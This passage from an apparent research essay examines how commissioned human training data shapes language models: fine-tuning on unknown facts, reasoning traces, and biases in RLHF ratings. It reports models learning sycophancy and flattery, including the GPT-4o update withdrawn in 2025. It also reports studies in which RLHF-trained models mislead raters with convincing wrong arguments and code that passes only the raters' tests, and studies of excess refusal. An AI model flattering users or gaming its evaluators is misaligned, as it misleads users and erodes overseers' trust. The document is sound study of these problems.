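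In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how particular people would respond to news videos, political blogs, family disputes and other material. Their data included 216,000 responses from 26,000 users. Models fine-tuned on the responses copied people's tone well, but wrote too much and frequently took the opposite side from the person they were imitating. Wu and colleagues report that fine-tuning did worse than every other approach they tried, including the original model without further training. Their own method used reinforcement learning to reward a model for first working out the person's stance, emotions and goals. It did best, but scored only about 13% on average.

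People wrote these responses for their own purposes, so imitation can copy surface habits even from unpaid text. The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning, because a language model judged the results and the winning method had trained on similar judgments, though from a different judge. A separate study, in which 111 people compared simulated replies with their own, did not include the fine-tuned models.

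Gu and colleagues used a collection of researchers' introductions to test models on material that differed from their training data. They trained the models on researchers' earlier papers and asked them to develop ideas on each researcher's newest topic. When one Qwen model learned from all the researchers together, its word overlap with the real introductions rose from 23.1 to 27.2, but its score for following the researcher's pattern of reasoning fell from 3.44 to 2.59 out of 5. A Llama model's word overlap also rose, while its reasoning score fell less, from 3.00 to 2.72.

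Gu and colleagues suggest that averaging many people's habits may have erased what distinguished them. Training could also have weakened the models more generally. The Qwen model's reasoning score rose to 3.97 without training when the prompt included guidance based on theories of cognition, so the original model could do better than its usual answers suggested. However, another model gave all these scores, and the human evaluation did not cover the trained models.

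An earlier paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), found a similar gap in open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated many of the models' answers as highly as ChatGPT's, but the models improved little on tasks that the training data did not cover well. A developer relying on these ratings would have overestimated the models.

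### Stating facts that the model does not know

A lawyer who cites a court decision in a demonstration may know it from practice or have looked it up. If the model learned nothing about the decision in pretraining, fine-tuning trains it to produce a name it doesn't know. It might memorise this one decision, or it might learn to supply a plausible name whenever an answer seems to need one. More knowledgeable workers can therefore make the problem worse, even if every statement they write is true.

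Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with simple questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked Google's PaLM 2 each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, taking its top answer and 16 sampled answers each time. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on different kinds of fact and tested it on new questions.

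| Facts used for fine-tuning | Accuracy when training stopped at its best point | Accuracy after 50 passes through the data | Accuracy on well-known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes the top answer | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Correct only in sampled answers | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

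Once the model had memorised the unknown facts, it got many questions wrong that it could previously answer. It learned these facts much more slowly than familiar ones, so stopping training early avoided most of the damage. Training on facts the model sometimes got right gave better results than training on facts it already knew well, probably because it taught the model to use uncertain knowledge.

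Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a linear model to the results. Let *k* be the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *u* the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. Then

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

for the types of question in the training data, and

accuracy (%) = 36.2 + 3.2*k* − 3.0*u*

for types that were not. If the model has learned everything in a dataset that is half unknown, the first equation gives 36.4%, compared with 44.2% for a dataset of only known facts. For unfamiliar types of question, the figures are 36.3% and 39.4%. The harm thus spreads beyond the training topics, but it is less than half as large.

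Demonstrations contain much more than isolated facts, so in *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took 3,468 answers from Open Assistant, a collection of chatbot conversations written by volunteers, and split each into separate claims. For each factual claim, a second model wrote five questions, and Qwen3-4B, the model they planned to fine-tune, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. The model knew 79.4% of the factual claims. The second model then rewrote the demonstrations without the unknown claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained.

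After ordinary fine-tuning, 36.0% of the claims in the model's biographies of 500 people were correct, compared with 56.2% after fine-tuning on the rewritten answers. The model improved mainly by becoming more cautious, as refusals rose from 4 to 252 and correct claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. These figures imply that false claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. Fine-tuning on a much larger collection did not solve the problem, as only 34.4% of claims were correct.

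Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data the same.

| Share of factual claims in training that the model knew | Correct claims in biographies | Refusals, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but only the model trained on answers that all matched what it had already learned refused often. That model could learn to associate refusals with facts it had not learned. The other two sets made this association harder to learn because they also included confident answers about such facts. The experiment started from a single model, used a small dataset, and did not hold the number of claims per answer constant, but it comes closest to testing the problem on ordinary demonstrations.

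Removing unknown claims can also make a model refuse prompts it should answer. The cautious model declined 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for creative writing. On a set of questions where half had no answer, it refused 79.1% of the unanswerable ones, up from 50.7%, but a larger share of its refusals were mistakes.

The accuracy of human-written training text may matter less than how well the text matches what the model already knows. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning (2025)* compared training on human-written Wikipedia text with training on the model's own writing, using the same number of claims for each. The researchers filtered the model's writing with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal state which claims were true. On biographies, a Mistral model got 54.9% of its claims right after training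 on the Wikipedia text and 76.6% after training on its own filtered writing. Filtering by comparison with the Wikipedia pages, instead of with the probe, gave 69.5%. On plots of films and books, training on the human-written text reduced a Llama 2 model's accuracy from 47.4% to 25.8%. The method still needs some human-written documents to train the probe.

### Guessing or forgetting

These results may occur because a model learns to guess whenever it is unsure, or because the new facts damage its memory of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to separate these two explanations. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and its accuracy on other facts it already knew fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. Without the unknown facts, its accuracy stayed at about 96%.

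They then invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names that resembled real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After training on 10,000 of these facts, the model's accuracy on real places had fallen by 10.3 percentage points with the city-like names and 2.1 with the codes. Names that were partly code had an intermediate effect. With a million facts, the city-like names caused a fall of 39 points and the codes no more than 4. If the model was simply learning to guess, both kinds of name should have done similar harm, because both were new to it.

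Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with a model of memory in which facts about similar subjects overlap. Each new fact changes the score of an answer to an old question by

learning rate × push towards the new answer × *ρ*

where *ρ* is how much the model's internal representations of the new and old subjects overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. The same lesson about a random code has little effect on Milan.

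The experiment is good evidence that facts interfere with one another, but it doesn't rule out guessing. A model could learn to guess about things with code-like names and behave normally when asked about a city. The two explanations may also apply to different errors. Kaplan and colleagues counted questions a model had previously answered correctly, while many of the false claims in Becker and colleagues' biographies were probably about things the model had never known.

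If interference is the main problem, developers can reduce it without rewriting the data. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises a model for departing from an earlier version's answers. In the experiment with 16,000 facts, this cut the fall in accuracy from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between parts of a text, also protected old facts but prevented the model from learning new ones. Standard fine-tuning on 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers written by a language model left accuracy only 2.6 points below its starting level. Severe forgetting therefore seems less likely when new facts are scattered through general instructions.

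Later training can also help. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from successive stages of training. The share of correct claims in the biographies it wrote rose from 30.7% after fine-tuning to 45.7% after preference training and 51.8% after reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, refusals rose from 9 to 229, and the number of correct claims changed little. On a second test with a wider range of subjects, the share hardly changed. The study did not compare models that started from different demonstrations, so it is only indirect evidence that later stages can overwrite some bad habits.

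### Buying the thoughts behind an answer

A finished answer also leaves out failed attempts and corrections. If a model makes a mistake in 2% of its steps and never notices, it gets through five steps without error 90% of the time and 50 steps only 36% of the time. If it catches and repairs four out of five mistakes, the figures become 98% and 82%. A test of short problems would hardly distinguish the two models. Relay's players also struggled with a bug that somebody had to go back and find, and finished code would not have shown a model how to find it.

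One remedy is to pay people to write down their thoughts. In late 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research organisation, announced the Visible Thoughts Project to test whether training language models to produce visible thoughts could make them easier to understand. The project did not aim to make the models more capable, though that was a possible side effect.

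Writers produced a text adventure in which a player typed actions and a "dungeon master" described what happened. Before each description, the writers recorded what the dungeon master was thinking, such as which character knew about the zombies or what the player was probably wondering about. MIRI planned to train a model to produce the thoughts first and then the story. Researchers could then edit a thought and see whether the story changed, which would help show whether the thoughts affected the output.

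Each complete adventure, or run, was to have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, mostly thoughts. MIRI estimated that a skilled author would need two months to write one. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and a further $1 million for a batch of 100. A run was long enough for one writer to keep track of a story for weeks, which a 20-minute item never allows. But MIRI made it optional to include thoughts in which the dungeon master notices that the story is stuck and backs up, so a writer could produce a complete run with few examples of recovering from a bad idea.

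From March 2023, MIRI paid new writers $10 a step, half the previous rate, or about $1 for every 30 words at the planned length. Applicants could first earn $100 for six to eight sample steps and an outline, then $50 for five more steps if the reviewers liked the first batch. This reduced the risk of someone writing a whole run that MIRI would reject.

MIRI gives two dates for the project's closure, May 31, 2023 and May 31, 2024. The later date must be right, because MIRI was still recruiting writers until October 12, 2023. It announced the closure without giving a reason or reporting any training results, so the closure is not evidence that the hypothesis was wrong. The project does show that long written thoughts are expensive to produce. Assuming 160 working hours a month, the original fee was about $62 an hour and the later one $31, and MIRI estimated that the planned 100 runs would take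 20 author-years.

### Reasoning without human traces

By the time the project closed, developers were close to showing that a model could learn to write long reasoning without human demonstrations. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model without demonstrations of reasoning, rewarding correct final answers and a required format. They had suspected that human reasoning patterns might restrict what the model explored. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches.

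R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages, so the researchers began training the main model, R1, on a few thousand examples in a more readable style. An early version fine-tuned on these examples scored 59.0% on the same competition. Reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0%, and further training brought the final model to 79.8%. The starting examples shaped how the model wrote but did not permanently limit its mathematical ability. However, people had made these examples by editing R1-Zero's output, so they were not entirely human-written.

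The model had read many worked solutions and arguments during pretraining, so training it without demonstrations does not mean that it learned to reason without people. The method also needs a reliable score, which is easy to get for a competition problem but not for contract advice.

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) compared reasoning traces written by people with traces from a model. A Qwen model fine-tuned on only 20 long traces from another reasoning model outperformed a much larger model built for mathematics. Traces written by people did not work as well, even after several rounds of editing to improve them. This does not prove that human reasoning is worse training material, because the model traces may have been more thorough or closer to what the Qwen model already tended to write. Du and colleagues still thought that carefully prepared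 human traces could work.

The problem-solving habits that traces demonstrate may matter more than whether their answers are correct. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models on a number puzzle with the same reinforcement learning. A Qwen model, which already tended to check its work and backtrack, improved far more than a Llama model. When they first fine-tuned the Llama model on examples of these habits, it caught up, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. This fits the earlier calculation about 16 attempts, since the examples made these habits common enough for training to reward. A buyer who accepts only polished, correct solutions could therefore remove examples of checking and backtracking that would have helped the model.

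### How much fine-tuning can add

If 20 examples can bring out long reasoning, most of the ability must already have been in the model. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed a more general version of this claim, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. After a large model was fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. In another test, training on up to 16 times as much data from one website did not improve the answers. About three quarters of the 1,000 examples came from community websites, so the result supports small, well-chosen datasets more than commissioned ones.

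Judging answers by overall impression makes the hypothesis look stronger than it is, because style influences the impression. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) used tests with correct answers. A handful of examples was enough to teach a model the style of a mathematical solution, but its accuracy kept rising as the researchers added more examples. Some of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in this conclusion. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments also count against a strict version of the hypothesis, because fine-tuning taught their model about 95% of the facts it had not known, though it lost some of the facts it already knew.

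The benefit of extra data also seems to vary by task. Becker and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B models fine-tuned on the 3,468 volunteer answers and on the much larger collection. The model trained on the smaller set scored slightly higher in school mathematics (83.6% against 80.7%) but much lower on following precise instructions, such as a required format (57.5% against 71.7%).

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for an ability to be "already present". If a model solves a problem after seeing 20 examples, it seems reasonable to say that the examples brought out an existing ability. After 100,000 examples, it is harder to tell whether training brought out the ability or built it. It is more useful for a buyer to measure how much each extra batch improves performance, and on what kind of test.

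When fine-tuning Llama 2 in 2023, Touvron and colleagues at Meta set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and got better results with a smaller number of higher-quality ones, stopping after they had collected 27,540. Demonstrations from different vendors could produce markedly different models, so they had to check the data carefully. When they examined 180 examples, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written by hand, and they decided to put more of their annotation effort into having people compare answers.

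## Quick ratings used as a reward signal

Choosing between two answers is quicker than writing one, so the comparisons that Meta's researchers turned to are cheap to collect. In the 20 minutes one worker spends writing about the contract clause, another might compare five or ten pairs of model-written answers. Each comparison contains less information, though, because it records which answer won but not why. A reward model trained on thousands of these choices learns to favor whatever features distinguish the winning answers. If longer answers usually win, length may predict the choices about as well as legal accuracy does, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write longer answers.

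### How a bias enters a choice

Statisticians call the formula that turns two scores into a probability the Bradley–Terry model. With a term for bias, it becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ*q* + *β*Δ*s*)

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). Here Δ*q* is how much better A is than B, Δ*s* is how much more A has of some surface feature, such as length, and *β* is the weight that raters put on that feature.

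Suppose A is the worse answer, with Δ*q* = −0.5. Unbiased raters would still choose it 38% of the time by mistake. If A's more polished style adds *β*Δ*s* = 1, the total is 0.5 and they choose A 62% of the time.

A short time budget can have the same effect even when the bias is much weaker. Raters can see bullet points at a glance but need minutes to check a legal claim, so a hurried rater may notice only part of the difference in quality. Suppose the style is worth 0.3. If raters notice the whole difference in quality, A wins 45% of the time. If they notice only 40% of it, Δ*q* is in effect −0.2 and A wins 52%. The worse answer now gets the higher score, though a buyer might overlook a seven-point change in the ratings.

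Paying more people to rate each pair reduces random error but not a bias they share. The table gives the chance that a majority chooses the worse answer in the first example.

| Raters per pair | No shared bias | Shared bias of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 62% |
| 11 | 20% | 80% |
| 101 | under 1% | over 99% |

A buyer who kept only the pairs on which raters agreed would therefore keep this mistake. But tastes that differ between raters cancel out. If half the raters liked the polished style and the other half disliked it just as much, A would win about 40% of individual ratings, and a large panel would nearly always choose B.

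### Why optimisation magnifies it

A model that imitates examples becomes biased roughly in proportion to the share of biased examples in its data. If a model wrote answers like A and answers like B equally often, and the developer fine-tuned it on the winners, it would then write answers like A 62% of the time.

Reinforcement learning instead multiplies the odds of the A style by e^(0.5/*λ*), where *λ* is the strength of the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point (*β* in the previous section's formula). If *λ* is 1, the model again writes answers like A 62% of the time. If *λ* is 0.1, the odds become 148 to 1, and the model writes like A, the worse style, 99% of the time. Even if it had started by writing like A in only 5% of answers, it would end at 89%.

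Hard questions suffer most. Suppose a model writes many answers to one question and training favours those with the highest scores. If quality and style vary independently and both follow a normal distribution, the share of the improvement in score that comes from style is

Var(*βs*) / (Var(*q*) + Var(*βs*))

If the standard deviation is 0.5 for quality and 1 for the value that raters put on style, style supplies 80% of the improvement in ratings. When a question is too hard for the model, its answers are all about equally poor, so training selects mostly for style. Style can also keep changing after quality has reached its limit, since an answer that is already correct can still get longer.

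A stronger penalty or a shorter training run limits the damage, but also limits what the model learns from good ratings. The severity of the problem depends on the size of *β*, which researchers have tried to measure for several features.

### Length and a confident tone

Some of the evidence on length comes from unpaid people. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained a model against a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. According to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the trained model learned to write long answers of lower quality. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preference judgments.

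Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human-written answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, yet people preferred them 39% of the time, apparently because of their wordy, chatty style. People still preferred the human-written answers more often, so style did not outweigh everything else.

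Hosking and colleagues studied how different errors affect a single overall rating. Crowd workers checked 900 responses, including news summaries and how-to guides, for ten kinds of error. Other workers scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

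The workers also struggled to judge each quality separately. When the researchers inserted an answer to a different question, the workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to call it factually wrong and self-contradictory. Asking for separate ratings of accuracy and relevance therefore doesn't guarantee that workers will judge them independently.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of 1,500 responses by giving the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in confident answers. The workers reported more factual errors than usual in cautious answers, but the researchers found fewer, perhaps because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Responses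 that seemed more assertive tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68.

This correlation can't show whether confidence raises the score or good answers just sound more confident. The changes in tone are better evidence of a bias, though the researchers acknowledge that the checks behind them were not strictly unbiased. Evidence that training amplifies the bias is weaker. At the same level of rated quality, Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's models, which learned from preference scores in a different way. But the models also differed in other respects, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

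### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in HH-RLHF, a set of preference judgments that Anthropic collected from crowd workers. They described each pair of responses by 23 features and used a statistical model to find which ones predicted the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. The workers also tended to prefer truthful responses, so the two preferences conflict mainly when the user is wrong.

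But agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) classified users' claims by whether they were valid. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user, using a method that matched people's labels about 92% of the time in tests. The researchers applied it to HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, from a website where visitors compare answers from different models, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries. The table compares the preferred response with the other one.

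| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in each of the first two datasets and 52% in the third. If two answers are otherwise equal, a 59% win rate corresponds to *β*Δ*s* of about 0.36. With *λ* at 0.1, optimisation would turn an even split between agreeable and less agreeable answers into 97% agreeable ones. The answers in these datasets were not otherwise equal, so this calculation illustrates how much a modest preference could grow and does not estimate the growth in any real model.

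Much of the preference for agreement was also reasonable. In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement by 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and by 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. On invalid claims of that kind, Chatbot Arena's visitors favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it, by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the size of the bias depends on who the raters are, what they see and what instructions they get. They also point out that a dataset full of valid claims might still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

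The Chatbot Arena result suggests that paid raters are not the main source of the problem, and so does an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said afterwards that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The users were unpaid, asked about their own concerns and had as long as they liked to decide, so neither payment nor a time limit can explain the fault. Rewarding answers on first impressions, before finding out whether they are right, is enough to cause it.

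People giving such ratings may not recognise flattery. In an experiment cited by *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Sycophancy also has causes other than preference data. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

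### Familiar wording and lost variety

Raters also tend to prefer text that feels familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and reports finding it in preference datasets. The paper argues that this bias is a main cause of mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time even though many good ones exist.

The earlier formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the surface feature is familiarity, measured by the log-probability that the starting model *π*₀ assigns to a response. Reinforcement learning then leads towards

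*π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y* | *x*)^(1 + *β*/*λ*) · e^(*q*(*x*, *y*)/*λ*)

If *β* is 0.2 and *λ* is 0.1, the exponent on *π*₀ is 3. A model that originally named the hero of a story Anna half the time, Maria 30% of the time and Ingrid 20% would end up choosing them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time, even if all three names were equally good. More ratings would not restore the lost variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise points out that a reward model that estimates people's preferences perfectly can still preserve their typicality bias.

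*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites experiments by Liu in which fine-tuning on demonstrations preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, models' answers to a question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Some of this uniformity is desirable, because many of the questions have one right answer. Fine-tuning on demonstrations doesn't guarantee the right amount of variety either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models could be too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and dataset.

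Typicality bias is a less convincing explanation for words that readers associate with chatbots, such as "delve". These words are uncommon in ordinary English, so a preference for familiar text should have made them rarer. Raters may instead reward prose that sounds educated. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between the complexity of a response's language and its overall score, but they did not study individual words.

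A repeated pattern can also come straight from the training examples. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. This evidence is unusually direct, and researchers could obtain it only because the model's developer had published the data.

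Some remedies for lost variety change the preference data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one method that keeps good but rare responses when choosing training pairs and another that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues suggest asking the model for several answers together with the probability of each, which requires no training. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared their prompt with a plain request for many answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o on a set of simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the original probability prompt covered 77.6%. Users may therefore be able to recover much of the lost variety by asking for it.

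### When training makes errors harder to spot

These studies measure what raters like. Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on such preferences makes it better at convincing people that its wrong answers are correct. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

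The researchers tried three rewards, two for reading and one for programming:

- A reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages.
- A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.
- An automatic score for passing the two simplest tests of a program, chosen because the raters in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, then judged the reading answers, and ten students with programming experience judged the code. They had three minutes for a reading answer and ten for a program. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and programmers earned up to $9. Wen and colleagues had already removed applicants who did badly in training, including some who appeared to be using ChatGPT. The raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement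 learning.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although the models became hardly any more accurate. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after the models were trained, so the rise was not due to a few gullible people. Raters also kept trying. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the newer code (558 seconds, compared with 540).

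The models' answers suggest how the raters went wrong. Before training, the reading model sometimes invented nonsensical evidence, or started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

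The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words. At 250 words a minute, reading one takes 15 minutes, so a rater could read about a fifth of it in the time allowed. The study had no group with more time, so it can't show how much the limit contributed. The limit applied only to the people who tested the finished models. Those whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the programming reward came from software.

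For comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Accuracy improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than under the other rewards. This supports their view that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but argue that this experiment greatly exaggerated it. They examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage, so neither could check an argument against it. The model being trained received only the opening of each passage, which they estimate was too little to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. A model that can't find the right answer and isn't rewarded for finding it can improve its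 score only by arguing more persuasively.

They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the missing text again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, although it no longer fell as the score increased. They did not repeat the human ratings or the other two settings. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut short, but had less reason to think this explained the result.

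According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they left the information out deliberately, since human judges often lack the full context too, but the original paper doesn't mention this. The experiment is therefore best read as showing what can happen when a reward can't reflect whether an answer is correct. A worker who compares two answers about a contract clause without seeing the contract also lacks the information to judge correctness, but nobody has measured how much commissioned data has this flaw.

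*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that optimising a slightly wrong reward can make a model jump abruptly to a persuasive style, but it uses Wen and colleagues' results as its example. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that RLHF can make models indifferent to truth, leading to empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims as well as sycophancy.

### Attempts to correct the ratings

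Giving raters more time is the most obvious remedy, but it may not be enough to put the better answer first. In the earlier example, with a style advantage of 0.3 and a quality difference of 0.5, raters have to notice more than 60% of the quality difference before the better answer gets the higher score. If extra minutes raised the share they notice from 20% to 50%, the ratings would be more accurate but the two answers would still be in the wrong order. More time also can't replace missing context, as METR found when contractors spent twice as long as maintainers scoring code and agreed less. None of the experiments in this section varied the time per rating and then trained a model on the results, so the gain from longer review remains unmeasured.

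Hosking and colleagues recommend using a selected group of trained raters with incentives to be accurate. Experts may notice more errors, but they can also share tastes. Asking them for their reasons lets a developer check what a preference was based on.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used such reasons to train a reward model. Their data came from HelpSteer3, in which expert raters compare responses and explain their choices. In one example, a user asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The experts preferred the second response because the first left out the product's name and ran over 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second response, but because it used emoji and its heading claimed that the advertisements were under 100 characters. An ordinary test of reward models would have counted o3-mini's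 choice as correct.

Wang and colleagues split the experts' explanations into separate points and trained their reward model to list its own reasons before giving a verdict. Its reward was

reward = match with the experts' reasons × correct verdict

where the second term is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A correct choice for irrelevant reasons therefore earned nothing. The resulting model scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, two tests of reward models, which was 3 and 7 points better than training on verdicts alone. The share of the experts' reasons that it found rose from 25% to 37%. When the researchers used it to train a language model, performance on creative writing improved by 7%.

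These are the clearest measured gains from correcting a reward model, but they don't show that raters approved fewer wrong answers afterwards. The method also treats the experts' reasons as correct, so it wouldn't remove a preference that most of them share and can justify.

A developer could instead estimate *β* and subtract *βs* from each score. But surface features often accompany quality. An answer that mentions the liability cap is longer than one that doesn't, so a penalty for length would also discourage that useful sentence. Estimating *β* properly requires pairs of answers that differ only in the surface feature, like those Hosking and colleagues tried to produce by varying the tone.

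Another option is to rebalance the preference data by recruiting more representative raters and giving less weight to examples that reward agreement with invalid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest this but have not tested how much it would help. Replacing human raters with a model that follows a rubric can introduce the same bias. In their experiment with a small Llama model, rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had mixed results.

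Raters could also read a critique written by another model before they choose. If the critique pointed out the missing liability cap, a rater with two minutes could take account of a problem they could not have found in that time. Wen and colleagues note that few studies of such assistance have tested it on errors that are hard to spot, the kind that matter most here. In the earlier debate experiment, reading arguments for both sides did not help people with limited access to a passage, which is a reason for caution. If developers also train the critic on raters' approval, they reward it for being convincing, just as they do the model it criticises.

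## Effects on a model's values and character

More time and better evidence help raters when a question has one right answer. On a question such as whether to abolish the death penalty, raters can have all the information they want and still disagree. A model that learns from their choices may pick up their opinions as well as a writing style.

People often confuse three ways this data may affect a model's values and character. The model may express the opinions of the people a supplier recruited, adopt a character that workers wrote to instructions, or learn a general habit of satisfying whoever checks the work. Suppose a chatbot refuses to take sides on the death penalty. Perhaps its raters had no strong views, or the style guide required neutrality, or training taught the model that a neutral answer is safest when it has no evidence of the grader's views. New raters would change the answer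 only if the first explanation were right, and a new style guide only if the second were. If the third were right, the model would take a side once it had evidence of which side its grader was on.

### Whose opinions a model expresses

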